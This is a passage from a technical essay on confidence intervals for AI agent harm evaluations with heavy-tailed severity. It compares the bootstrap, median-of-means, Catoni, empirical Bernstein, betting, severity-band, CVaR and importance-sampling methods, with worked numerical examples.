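Burkholder's version of the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality covers martingale differences, which are scores whose expected value is zero given everything that came before. Their spread may depend on the past, so later scores could, for instance, become more variable after a severe failure.

The case p = 2 shows why this is enough. If interaction j comes after interaction i, the expected value of Yⱼ is still zero once Yᵢ is known. The expected value of YᵢYⱼ is therefore zero, so the variances add as before.

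For other values of p, a theorem Burkholder proved in 1966 replaces the imaginary second evaluation in the earlier proof. Under this theorem, if each score is multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, which may depend on earlier scores but not on the score itself, the p-norm of the sum grows by at most a constant factor. *The foundational inequalities of D.L. Burkholder and some of their ramifications* (Bañuelos, 2010) gives the smallest possible constant, which Burkholder found in 1984. It is p − 1 for p of at least 2, and 1/(p − 1) for p between 1 and 2.

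The factors can be plus and minus signs, and applying the same signs twice restores the original scores. The norms of the signed and unsigned sums are therefore each at most this constant times the other. Averaging over random signs and using Khintchine's inequality then gives V. A later version of the theorem for vectors is more direct. If each score is placed on its own axis, the length of the vector sum is exactly V, so ‖T‖ₚ and ‖V‖ₚ are also each at most the same constant times the other.

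The constants are larger than for independent scores. At p = 4 the constant is 3, which is 81 in fourth powers, compared with 3 in fourth powers for independent scores. Burkholder's theorem also requires p to be above 1, and its constant grows without limit as p approaches 1. If the tail index is 1.1, only values of p below 1.1 give a finite bound, so the constant is above 10. The best constant for bounding V by T is known only for p up to 2, according to *Sharp moment estimates for martingales with uniformly bounded square functions* (2021).

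The inequality is useful when testers choose each prompt in response to earlier results. Expected severity then changes from one prompt to the next, so evaluators have to subtract each prompt's own expected severity instead of a fixed μ. The inequality bounds the difference between total harm and the sum of these expectations. The average score therefore estimates mean harm for the prompts the testers chose, which may be much higher than mean harm for ordinary users' prompts.

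When interactions share an unknown cause of harm, earlier outcomes can change the harm expected from later ones. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of containing a flaw. If the flaw is present, each interaction independently has a 0.1 probability of causing harm of 1. Otherwise, there is no harm. Before testing, mean harm is 0.01. After the first harmful interaction, the evaluators know that the flaw is present, so the expected harm from the next interaction rises to 0.1. After ten harmless interactions and no harmful ones, it falls to about 0.004. The harm scores minus 0.01 are therefore not martingale differences. Burkholder's inequality still applies if evaluators subtract the updated expectation from each score, but it then bounds the error of those predictions, which can be small even when average harm is far from 0.01.

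With 1,000 interactions, the usual 95% interval is about 0.08 to 0.12 if the flaw is present and exactly zero if it isn't. It almost never contains 0.01, and more interactions only make it narrower around the wrong value.

The interval contains the mean harm for this particular update about as often as it should, because the interactions are independent once we know whether the flaw is present. That mean is either 0.1 or zero. But the interval doesn't describe the risk from the next update, which may or may not have a flaw of its own. To estimate that risk, the developer needs results from many updates, and 1,000 interactions with each of 50 updates would provide only 50 independent observations.

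## Intervals that need weaker assumptions

Several alternatives to the variance-based error bar remain valid in cases where it fails. They still require independent interactions, or independent clusters if some harms share a cause. By the Bahadur–Savage theorem, they must also assume something about harms that the sample may not contain. The assumption can be a limit on the variance, a maximum severity or a particular shape for the tail, and it largely determines how wide the interval is.

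### The bootstrap

Bootstrapping imitates repeated evaluations by randomly resampling the data. Each resample is n scores drawn with replacement from the original n, and the spread of the resampled averages estimates the error in the original average.

When the variance is infinite, the bootstrap doesn't work even in large samples. A resample omits the largest score 37% of the time, includes it once 37% of the time, and includes it more than once 26% of the time. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.5 and 10,000 interactions, the largest score is typically about 464, so each copy of it moves the resampled average by about 0.046. The real error of the average is of the same order (10,000 to the power −1/3, or 0.046). With a million interactions, both figures fall to 0.01, so the largest score matters as much relative to the error as before. The resampled averages therefore depend heavily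 on the few largest scores in this evaluation, and another evaluation of the same agent would give a noticeably different spread. Athreya proved in 1987 that the bootstrap distribution of the average stays random in this case, however large n is.

Smaller resamples solve this problem. Suppose evaluators draw only 100 scores from their 10,000 each time. The largest score then appears in only 1% of resamples. The largest score in a typical resample is about 22, and about 100 scores in the full data exceed that, so no single score has much influence. Subsampling also uses smaller samples but draws them without replacement. For both methods, the theory requires the resample size to grow with n, but more slowly than n.

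The result applies to evaluations with 100 interactions, and converting it to 10,000 requires the tail index. At an index of 1.5, the error shrinks by a factor of 4.6 between the two sizes, compared with 10 if the variance is finite. Romano and Wolf avoided the conversion in 1999 by subsampling the t-statistic, which has the same limiting distribution at both sizes. Evaluators calculate t in each subsample, treating the full-sample average as the true mean, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results in place of −1.96 and 1.96.

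The two new multipliers can differ in size, which is useful for harm because the interval usually has to extend further above the average than below it. A physics paper, *Addressing the Infinite Variance Problem in Fermionic Monte Carlo Simulations* (2025), also recommends separate lower and upper multipliers when the tail index is between 1 and 2. Subsampling needs a lot of data, because each subsample has to be large enough for the t-statistic to be close to its limiting distribution, but tiny compared with the full sample. If the full sample contains no severe failures, the subsamples won't contain any either.

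If the variance is finite, evaluators can bootstrap the t-statistic with full-sized resamples. Bloznelis and Putter showed that this is more accurate than the normal approximation when the third moment is also finite. Müller proved that the advantage disappears for Pareto-like tails with an index between 2 and 3. At an index of 2.5, the distribution of the t-statistic approaches the normal distribution no faster than n^(−0.25), while the bootstrapped distribution approaches it at least as fast as n^(−0.3). The bootstrapped distribution is therefore too close to normal and has most of the normal approximation's error. That error comes from scores above σ√n, but the largest score in a typical sample is only of order n^0.4, so nearly all evaluations have no such score to resample.

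The bootstrap can still help in small samples. In Müller's simulations with 50 scores from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2.5, bootstrapping the ordinary 5% t-test reduced its false rejection rate from 13.6% to 8.6%. But for the mixture of 95% narrow normal and 5% lognormal scores, where many samples contain very few lognormal scores, it reduced the rate only from 18.8% to 17.6%.

### Median of means and Catoni's estimator

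Evaluators can also replace the sample average with an estimator such as the median of means. To compute it, they divide the interactions into k blocks of equal size, average the scores in each block, and report the median of the k averages. One enormous score can then distort only one block's average.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that this works whenever the variance is finite. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average has at least a 75% chance of being within 2σ/√(n/k) of mean harm. The median can be further away only if at least half of the blocks are, which has a probability of at most e^(−k/8). With k equal to 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, the error is at most

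σ × √(32 × log(1/δ) / n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and k is 24.

Catoni proposed a different estimator in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010). The sample average is the number y for which the deviations Hᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator shrinks large deviations before adding them, and solves

Σ ψ(a(Hᵢ − y)) = 0

One choice of ψ is log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, with the mirror image for negative x. This is close to x for small deviations but grows only logarithmically for large ones. The constant a depends on σ, n and the confidence level. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error is below

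σ × √(2 × log(2/δ) / (n − 2 × log(2/δ)))

The table compares the guarantees for 10,000 interactions and a σ of 1,000, as in the one-in-a-million example. Each figure is the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval.

| Estimator | 95% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average (Chebyshev) | 45 | 10,000 |
| Median of means | 98 | 210 |
| Catoni's estimator | 27 | 54 |

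At 95% confidence, the median of means has a worse guarantee than the sample average, and the guarantee for Catoni's estimator is less than twice as good. Both estimators have much better guarantees than the sample average at very high confidence levels. If we know only σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives nearly the best possible guarantee for the sample average, and its width is proportional to 1/√δ. The widths for the median of means and Catoni's estimator grow only like the square root of log(1/δ).

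Inconveniently, both estimators depend on the confidence level, so a 95% interval and a 99% interval from the same data can have different centres. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) proved in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that no single estimator has this kind of guarantee at a range of confidence levels for every distribution with finite variance. Such an estimator does exist if evaluators know the variance to within a constant factor.

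The median of means also works when the variance is infinite, provided that some moment of order p between 1 and 2 is finite. Let M be E|H − μ|^p. With slightly more blocks, the error is at most

8 × M^(1/p) × (12 × log(1/δ) / n)^(1 − 1/p)

This rate has the same power of n as Marcinkiewicz and Zygmund's law of large numbers. Devroye and colleagues show that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for all distributions with the same M. So if evaluators allow for infinite variance, they can't have a valid interval whose width always shrinks like 1/√n.

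The improvement is again in how the width depends on δ, the allowed chance of error. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi studied these estimators in *Bandits with heavy tail* (2012), for the problem of choosing repeatedly between options with heavy-tailed rewards. Under their bounds with p = 1.4, reducing δ from 5% to one in a million makes the guaranteed width about 2,300 times larger for the sample average, but only about 1.5 times larger for the median of means. Catoni's original guarantee needs a finite variance, but *A generalized Catoni's M-estimator under finite α-th moment assumption* (2020) extends his method to distributions with a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2.

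Bubeck and colleagues also analyse a truncated mean, which counts a score as zero if it exceeds a limit that rises with each interaction. The limit depends on an upper bound for E|H|^p. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.5, E|H|^1.4 is 15. If evaluators knew this, they would get a 95% interval of about ±2.9 with 10,000 interactions and ±0.8 with a million. Mean harm is 3, so from the first interval they would learn little more than that mean harm is below about 6. The usual error bar with 10,000 interactions is typically ±0.14, about 20 times narrower, but its coverage can't be much above 80%.

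### The variance that evaluators don't know

All these guarantees contain σ or another moment. Evaluators can compute the median of means without knowing σ, but they need σ to put an interval around the result. Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) point out in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* that an error bound that depends on an unknown σ doesn't provide a computable interval.

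Using the sample standard deviation instead brings back the original problem. In the one-in-a-million example, the sample standard deviation is typically about 10,000 times too small. Catoni's interval then shrinks from ±27 to ±0.003 around an estimate of 0.01, and misses the true mean of 1.01.

Hammouda and colleagues measure the difficulty with an "effective sample size". They consider only scores whose squared distance from the mean is at most nw/log(1/δ) times the variance, where w is a number between 0 and 1. They then find the largest w for which these scores contribute at least a share w of the variance. The effective sample size is nw, and the shortest possible valid interval has a length of order

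σ × √(log(1/δ) / (nw))

In our example with 10,000 interactions, the severe failures are too far from the mean to count. The other scores contribute about a millionth of the variance, so the effective sample size is 0.01. The interval shrinks as n grows only if the effective sample size is at least a constant multiple of log(1/δ), and log(1/δ) is about 3 at the 95% level. At about 3 million interactions, the severe failures come within the limit and w jumps to nearly 1.

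Evaluators can't estimate w from their data either, so they have to assume a minimum value for it. Hammouda and colleagues prove that the interval must then be long enough for that minimum, even if the true w is much larger. Their method divides the data into blocks, takes the median of the blocks' variance estimates, and widens the interval to allow for variance the blocks could have missed.

Another possible assumption is a limit on kurtosis, which *High confidence estimates of the mean of heavy-tailed real random variables* (2009) uses to construct intervals when the variance is unknown. But *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* warns against relying on the ordinary sample variance even with this limit. If the kurtosis is κ, the paper's bound for the sample variance is useless at the 95% level until n exceeds about 20κ, which is 20 million interactions for the one-in-a-million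 agent. The paper provides better variance estimators.

### Estimators that discount severe harm

The robust estimators also reduce the influence of large scores, although for harm those scores are often the most important part of the data. Suppose one severe failure appears among the 10,000 interactions, and the evaluators know that σ is 1,000. Catoni's estimator counts the harm of 1,000,000 as about 220,000, which gives an estimate of 22 instead of the sample average of 100. The truncated mean ignores the failure, as it would any severe failure in roughly the first 3 million interactions. Lugosi and Mendelson describe a trimmed mean that uses half of the data to set a limit and reduces larger scores in the other half to that limit. Here the limit would be 1, so a harm of 1,000,000 in the second half would count the same as a minor failure.

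These reductions help in a sample of 10,000, because a severe failure makes the ordinary average far too high. In larger samples, they can hide a well-documented problem. With 10 million interactions and ten severe failures, the sample average is 1.01, which is exactly right. The ten failures affect at most ten of the 24 blocks, so the median of means is about 0.01. Its guaranteed interval is still valid, since it extends 3.1 in each direction, but reporting the estimate without the interval would understate mean harm by a factor of 100.

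Researchers in robust statistics often want to ignore extreme values because they suspect recording errors. Müller distinguishes this from the case in which the extreme values belong to the population of interest. If an agent really deleted a database, that harm belongs to the population, and excluding it changes the quantity the evaluators are estimating.

Tang and Han (2021), in *Hypothesis Test of a Truncated Sample Mean for the Extremely Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, show how truncating scores can produce a valid interval for the truncated mean rather than the true mean. They count scores above a cut-off as zero and calculate the t-statistic from the result. Even if the original variance is infinite, this statistic approaches a normal distribution exactly when the expected number of scores above the cut-off grows without limit. In the Pareto example with 10,000 interactions, a cut-off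 of 21.5 removes about 100 scores. The resulting interval for the truncated mean is about 2.35 ± 0.05, which excludes the true mean of 3.

Raising the cut-off doesn't solve this. In large samples from this distribution, the gap between the two means is about 1.7 × √h standard errors, where h is the expected number of scores above the cut-off. The normal approximation is accurate only when h is large, but the gap is then also large compared with the width of the interval.

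### Intervals for a known maximum

If evaluators know the maximum possible severity L, they can avoid σ altogether. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, compare two kinds of limit on how far mean harm can be above the sample average. For severities between 0 and L, each of the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

Hoeffding: L × √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

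Empirical Bernstein: S × √(2 × log(2/δ) / n) + L × 7 × log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The margin in Hoeffding's limit depends only on L, n and δ, so it is the same whether an agent's scores are consistent or erratic. The empirical Bernstein limit uses the sample standard deviation S. Its second term allows for S being too small because the sample is missing rare severe scores. This term shrinks like 1/n, much faster than Hoeffding's margin.

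These intervals can be practical when the maximum possible loss is low. In the earlier example of an agent whose refund losses are between $1 and $20, the average loss is about $2.55. With 10,000 losses, the usual 95% error bar is about ±6 cents, a two-sided empirical Bernstein interval is about ±11 cents, and Hoeffding's is ±26 cents. The empirical Bernstein interval is a little less than twice as wide as the usual one, but its guarantee holds for every distribution of losses between $1 and $20.

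Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed intervals based on betting in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Divide each severity by L to get a score X between 0 and 1. To test whether the mean of X could be as high as m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that scores will be lower than m. If the gambler stakes a share s of the current wealth, the next score multiplies that wealth by

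1 + s × (m − X) / (1 − m)

If the mean is m or more, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Evaluators can therefore reject m if the gambler's wealth reaches $20. The upper limit on mean harm is L times the largest m that they can't reject.

The gambler can change the stake from one interaction to the next, as long as it doesn't depend on scores the gambler hasn't seen yet. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains that good strategies are designed to make wealth grow as fast as possible when m is wrong. In one comparison by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, using scores with a small variance and an asymmetric distribution, betting intervals were narrower than those from the other methods.

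The limits can also be valid at every sample size at once, so evaluators may check the results after each interaction and stop whenever they like. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) notes that, at any sample size fixed in advance, such limits form an ordinary confidence interval.

### Müller's model of the tail

Müller's test doesn't need a maximum severity or a known variance. It assumes that the variance is finite and that the extreme tails are close to a generalized Pareto distribution. The default version works as follows:

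1. Set aside the eight largest and eight smallest scores.
2. Describe each group of eight with extreme value theory, using three unknown parameters for location, scale and shape.
3. Treat the average of the remaining scores as normally distributed. Removing the largest scores lowers the expected value of the rest, by an amount that the tail parameters determine.
4. Test each possible value of the mean against all these statistics together, and put the values that the test doesn't reject into the interval.

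The tail parameters are unknown, so Müller used a computer to find a test whose false rejection rate stays at or very near 5% across a wide range of their values. The search took about an hour on a 24-core machine, but evaluators can apply the finished test almost instantly. The test needs at least 50 independent scores, and a version that uses four scores from each tail needs at least 25.

The table shows false rejection rates at the 5% level for the bootstrap and for Müller's test. It also shows the average length of Müller's interval as a multiple of the ordinary t-interval's length.

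| Distribution of scores | Bootstrap, n = 50 | Müller, n = 50 | Length, n = 50 | Bootstrap, n = 500 | Müller, n = 500 | Length, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.11 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 1.00 |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 7.4% | 3.3% | 1.43 | 6.1% | 4.5% | 1.12 |
| Lognormal | 6.9% | 3.2% | 1.26 | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.24 |
| Pareto, xi = 0.4 | 8.6% | 5.2% | 1.16 | 6.4% | 4.1% | 1.42 |
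| 95% narrow normal, 5% lognormal | 17.6% | 12.2% | 1.10 | 7.7% | 3.2% | 1.57 |

For the Pareto scores with 50 observations, Müller's test falsely rejects 5.2% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary test, and its interval is only 16% longer. With 500 normal scores, its interval is no longer than the ordinary one. The symmetric Student's t distribution is the least favourable case for Müller's test, because the ordinary test is already valid there and the longer interval brings no benefit.

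Müller also tested the method on the incomes of US mortgage applicants, which he divided into 300 groups by state, gender and other characteristics. In samples of 100 incomes, the ordinary test had a false rejection rate below 10% in only about 40% of the groups, and the new test did much better.

The theoretical advantage is smaller than these results suggest. For a tail index of 2.5, Müller proves that the approximation error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−0.28), compared with n^(−0.25) for the ordinary test. The method also doesn't cover infinite variance. For that case, Müller cites methods by Peng and by Johansson that use the largest scores to estimate the tail's contribution to the mean, then add it to the contribution from the other scores. These methods need a good estimate of the tail index, and therefore many scores above the tail threshold.

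The mixture in the last row shows the main weakness of the approach, with a false rejection rate that is still 12.2%. A sample of 50 contains so few lognormal scores that the eight largest provide little information about the real tail.

### Upper limits when no severe failure appears

Suppose the one-in-a-million agent has a typical run of 10,000 interactions, with 100 harms of 1 and no severe failures. The usual error bar ends at 0.01 + 1.96 × 0.000995, or 0.012. Müller's test would give a similar result, because the eight largest scores all equal 1 and look like a very thin tail.

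If the evaluators know that no harm can exceed 1,000,000, the one-sided 95% limits are:

Hoeffding: 0.01 + 1,000,000 × √(log(20) / 20,000) = 12,239

Empirical Bernstein: 0.01 + 0.003 + 1,000,000 × 7 × log(40) / (3 × 9,999) = 861

The 0.003 comes from the sample standard deviation. Nearly all of the 861 comes from the term that allows for missing severe scores.

A more direct calculation gives a lower limit. Suppose the evaluators decided before the test to count every harm above 1 as severe, and let q be the probability of such a harm. The chance of seeing none in 10,000 interactions is (1 − q)^10,000, which falls to 5% when

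q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) = 0.0002995

They can therefore be 95% confident that q is no higher than this. Multiplying this bound by the maximum harm gives 299.5. Harms of up to 1 add at most 1 to the mean, so the upper limit on mean harm is about 300.

Betting gives the same result if the gambler stakes everything each time (s = 1). Each harmless interaction then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m), so 10,000 of them turn $1 into $20 when m is 0.0002995. But a single severe failure leaves the gambler with nothing, and the upper limit is then 1,000,000. With s = 1/2, the limit is 599 with no severe failures and rises only to about 737 with one.

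| Method | What the evaluators have to know | Upper limit on mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Usual error bar | nothing | 0.012 |
| Catoni's estimator | σ is at most 1,000 | 27 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | σ is at most 1,000 | 45 |
| Median of means | σ is at most 1,000 | 98 |
| Exact limit on the severe failure rate | no harm exceeds 1,000,000 | 300 |
| Betting half of the wealth | no harm exceeds 1,000,000 | 599 |
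| Empirical Bernstein | no harm exceeds 1,000,000 | 861 |
| Hoeffding | no harm exceeds 1,000,000 | 12,239 |

The limits that use σ are the upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals. Mean harm is 1.01, and only the usual error bar has an upper limit below that. The other limits are 27 to 12,000 times the mean.

The limits based on σ look much better than those based on a maximum, but they assume more. If σ is at most 1,000, harms of 1,000,000 can't happen more than about once in a million interactions. To justify that bound on σ, the evaluators would need to know almost exactly how rare severe failures are, which is what they were testing the agent to find out. A maximum severity is easier to justify, for example if the payment system enforces it.

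If they know only a maximum, no valid method can reliably give a limit below about 300. An agent could have the same minor failures and a severe failure rate just below 0.0002995, which would make its mean harm just under 300. Slightly more than 5% of its evaluations would contain no severe failures and look like the data above. A method that gave a much lower limit for such data would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time for this agent.

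Only a smaller maximum harm, more interactions or further assumptions can lower the limit. If no severe failure occurs, the exact limit on severe failures' contribution to average harm is roughly three times the maximum harm divided by the number of interactions. With a maximum of 1,000,000, lowering that limit to 1 takes about 3 million interactions without a severe failure. The one-in-a-million agent has only a 5% chance of completing that many without one.

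## Reporting the rare severe failures separately

In the one-in-a-million example, valid upper limits on mean harm were far above the true value because the mean depends on failures that the sample didn't contain. Other features of the severity distribution are easier to measure. For instance, evaluators can estimate how often harm reaches a given level without knowing how much worse it can get. They could therefore report several such quantities instead of a single mean.

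### Rates by severity band

The simplest option is to divide severity into bands before looking at the data and count the interactions in each. Each interaction is either in a band or not, so if interactions are independent, the band's count follows a binomial distribution however heavy the tail is. The lower end of the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would have a 2.5% chance. This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time at every sample size. The table applies it to the customer-service agent.

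| Severity | Interactions out of 1,000 | Exact 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to under 10 | 40 | 2.9% to 5.4% |
| 10 to under 100 | 9 | 0.41% to 1.7% |
| 100 to under 1,000 | 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 0% to 0.37% |

With only one severe failure observed, the rate in the third row could be anywhere from one in 40,000 to one in 180. If every harm in that band has a severity of 100, the band contributes between 0.0025 and 0.56 to mean harm. The top of that range is higher than 0.43, the upper end of the usual error bar for all harm together. Each interval in the table has its own chance of missing the true value, so evaluators who want 95% confidence in all four at once should use 98.75% intervals.

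If no failure occurs and evaluators need only an upper limit, they can use the one-sided 95% limit from the previous section. This limit is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, or 0.3% after 1,000 interactions, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same calculation to work out when a test without failures is strong evidence. If the true failure rate is 1%, 299 prompts give a 95% chance of at least one failure. A run of 520 prompts without a failure cuts the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% to 7% of their previous value. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run cuts the odds on the higher rate only to 77%. Kaur points out that a stricter scoring rule, which also counts borderline outputs, raises the failure rate and makes it easier to measure. But the test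 then measures the rate of milder failures, which may not track the rate of catastrophes.

Each level of harm can be reported as a share of all responses or as a share of unsafe responses, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports both. If a developer halves the rate of every kind of failure, only the shares of all responses show the improvement. Test prompts may also differ from real use. Yu and colleagues note that refusal rates are calculated as if all categories of harm were equally common, although their frequencies in real requests differ by orders of magnitude.

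Exact binomial intervals still assume that interactions are independent. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark with mild, moderate and severe tiers of harm, outcomes for versions of the same case have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. A binomial interval would be much too narrow for these data, so the paper resamples whole cases.

### Quantiles and capped means

Evaluators can also choose a rate and estimate the severity exceeded at that rate. For example, the 99th percentile is the severity that 1% of interactions exceed. In a sample of 10,000 interactions, the number of scores above it is binomial with a mean of 100, and is between 81 and 120 about 95% of the time. When the number is in that range, the true percentile lies between the 121st-largest and 81st-largest scores, so those two scores form a 95% interval.

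This argument uses only ranks, so it is valid for any tail. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.5, the true 99th percentile is 21.5 and the interval typically runs from 19 to 25. With an index of 0.8, where mean harm is infinite, the percentile is 316 and the interval is typically about 250 to 410. A bell-curve formula for the error of a quantile would need more assumptions, because the error may not be normally distributed if the underlying distribution is irregular near the quantile (Zwingmann and Holzmann, 2016, *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*).

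The sample size limits how far into the tail this method reaches. The largest score is a valid 95% upper limit for a quantile only if at least one score exceeds that quantile in 95% of samples. With 10,000 interactions, this holds up to about the 99.97th percentile, by the rule of three. For the one-in-a-million agent, evaluators could typically report that severity is at most 1 in all but 0.03% of interactions, which is correct but leaves out the failures that contribute 99% of the agent's mean harm.

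A capped mean includes severe harms but limits how much each one counts. Evaluators choose a cap M, count any larger harm as M, and average the results. In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.5 and a cap of 25, capped harm has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 3.2. With 10,000 interactions, about 80 harms reach the cap, so the average is close to normally distributed and the usual error bar is about ±0.06.

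As with the truncated mean, that error bar is valid only for the capped quantity, and the interval of roughly 2.54 to 2.66 excludes the true mean harm of 3. A cap on scores doesn't prevent harm the way a $20 limit in a payment system would, so evaluators should report how often harm exceeded the cap. Here the rate is about 0.8%, with an exact interval from 0.6% to 1.0%.

### The tail average

Quantiles and capped means don't show how bad the worst cases get. The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is meant to capture this. At the 95% level, it is the mean severity of the worst 5% of interactions, which evaluators estimate by averaging the worst 5% of scores.

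*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses it to compare eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models rated each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. Two of these judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the eleven models compared. A response's score is the sum of −log(1 − h) over its four ratings h, so a rating close to 1 adds much more than several moderate ones. Some of the results are below.

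| Model | Mean score | Tail average (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into risk tiers rather than ranking them, because bootstrap intervals for the tail average separate only 80% of model pairs. Their table gives little support to their claim that averages hide large differences in the tail. Ranking all eleven models by tail average instead of by mean swaps only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the tail averages differ by at most 13%.

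Their error bars avoid infinite variance because the scores have a ceiling. The formula adds a millionth inside the logarithm to avoid taking the log of zero, so no rating can contribute more than about 13.8. With 901 prompts, each tail average still depends on only about 45 responses. Abhishek and colleagues also say that the scores, which are judges' ratings on a logarithmic scale, are not calibrated measures of real-world harm.

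For harm without a low ceiling, the tail average has the same weakness as the mean. Zwingmann and Holzmann prove that its error approaches a normal distribution if the squared values in the tail have a finite expectation. For harm, with q as the 95th percentile and f = 0.05, the variance of the estimate is then approximately

Var(max(H − q, 0)) / (f² × n)

Milder harms all count as zero here, so they can't affect whether the variance is finite. The variance is finite only if the tail index is above 2, which is also the condition for error bars on the mean. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) gives this condition as xi below 1/2.

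In the Pareto example with a tail index of 1.5, the true tail average is 22.1. As before, 37% of evaluations with 10,000 interactions contain no harm above the typical largest value. In those evaluations, the sample average is about 0.14 too low. All of that shortfall comes from the worst 5% of interactions, so the tail average is about 2.8 too low (0.14/0.05). The tail average's standard error is typically about 1.3, which makes the shortfall about 2.1 standard errors, slightly worse than the 1.9 for the mean.

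*Improved Estimator of the Conditional Tail Expectation* (Laidi, Rassoul and Ould Rouis, 2020) estimates the average loss beyond a high quantile when losses have a finite mean and infinite variance. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to losses above a threshold, and reports good coverage in simulations at reasonable sample sizes. Both methods rely on an estimate of the tail's shape parameter, ξ. Far into the tail, the average loss beyond a quantile is about 1/(1 − ξ) times that quantile. If ξ is 2/3 and evaluators estimate it from 200 losses above the threshold, its 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.90, so the multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 10.

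### Importance sampling

These summaries reveal little about failures too rare to appear in the sample. Importance sampling addresses this by drawing outputs from an altered version of the model that fails more often. Each output is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The total weight of the failures divided by the number of outputs drawn is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate, as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

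Suppose the original model fails once in a million outputs and the altered one fails 10% of the time, with every failing output 100,000 times more likely than under the original. Each failure then has a weight of 1/100,000. A sample of 500 outputs from the altered model contains about 50 failures, so the estimate of the original model's failure rate is about one in a million, with a standard error of around 13% of that.

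Now suppose that failures take two equally common forms, and that the altered model produces the first form 10% of the time but the second 100 times less often than the original model does. Nearly every sample of 500 contains failures of only the first form, so the estimate is half the true rate. Very rarely, the second form appears with a weight of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 200,000 times the true rate. This is the same problem as with the one-in-a-million agent, except that the rare, large values are weights rather than severities.

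Long outputs make extreme weights more likely, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. An output's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight for a 400-token output has a standard deviation of 2. If the logarithm of the weight also follows a bell curve, the weights have the same shape as the earlier lognormal example, in which the top 1% of values made up 37% of the total.

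Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, developed a check for heavy-tailed weights. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights, which number 300 in a sample of 10,000. The estimated shape, k̂, plays the role of xi:

- Below 0.5, the fitted distribution has a finite variance, so the central limit theorem applies.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the variance is infinite, but smoothed weights still give usable estimates and error bars in their simulations.
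- Above 0.7, convergence is impractically slow and the error bars are unreliable.

The smoothing replaces the largest weights with the values that the fitted distribution predicts for those ranks, capped at the largest original weight. This causes less bias than cutting off all large weights at one level. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the same thresholds.

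With a sample of 500 outputs, the check uses only 67 weights for the fit. By the formula used for toxicity scores, k̂ would have a standard error of about 0.2, which is as large as the gap between the two thresholds. The check also can't detect a form of failure that the altered model almost never produces. In the example with two forms, the weights of the sampled failures would give no sign of the problem.

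Studies from 2026 nonetheless report needing far fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates harmful-output probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang and colleagues tested estimation methods on more than 300 artificial events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events on GPT-2 Small rarer than one in 10 million, they used 128 samples per estimate, and 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They avoided judging methods by mean squared error because a finite number of repetitions can miss the rare, huge errors that dominate it.

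Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate a model's rate of rare failures by measuring the failure rate in an amplified version of the model, then either reweighting the failures or extrapolating the rate back to the original. Their estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements in 37 of 41 cases. Reweighting was more accurate when failures took a single form. When failures took several forms that amplification didn't always reproduce, reweighting was sometimes far off and extrapolation was more accurate.

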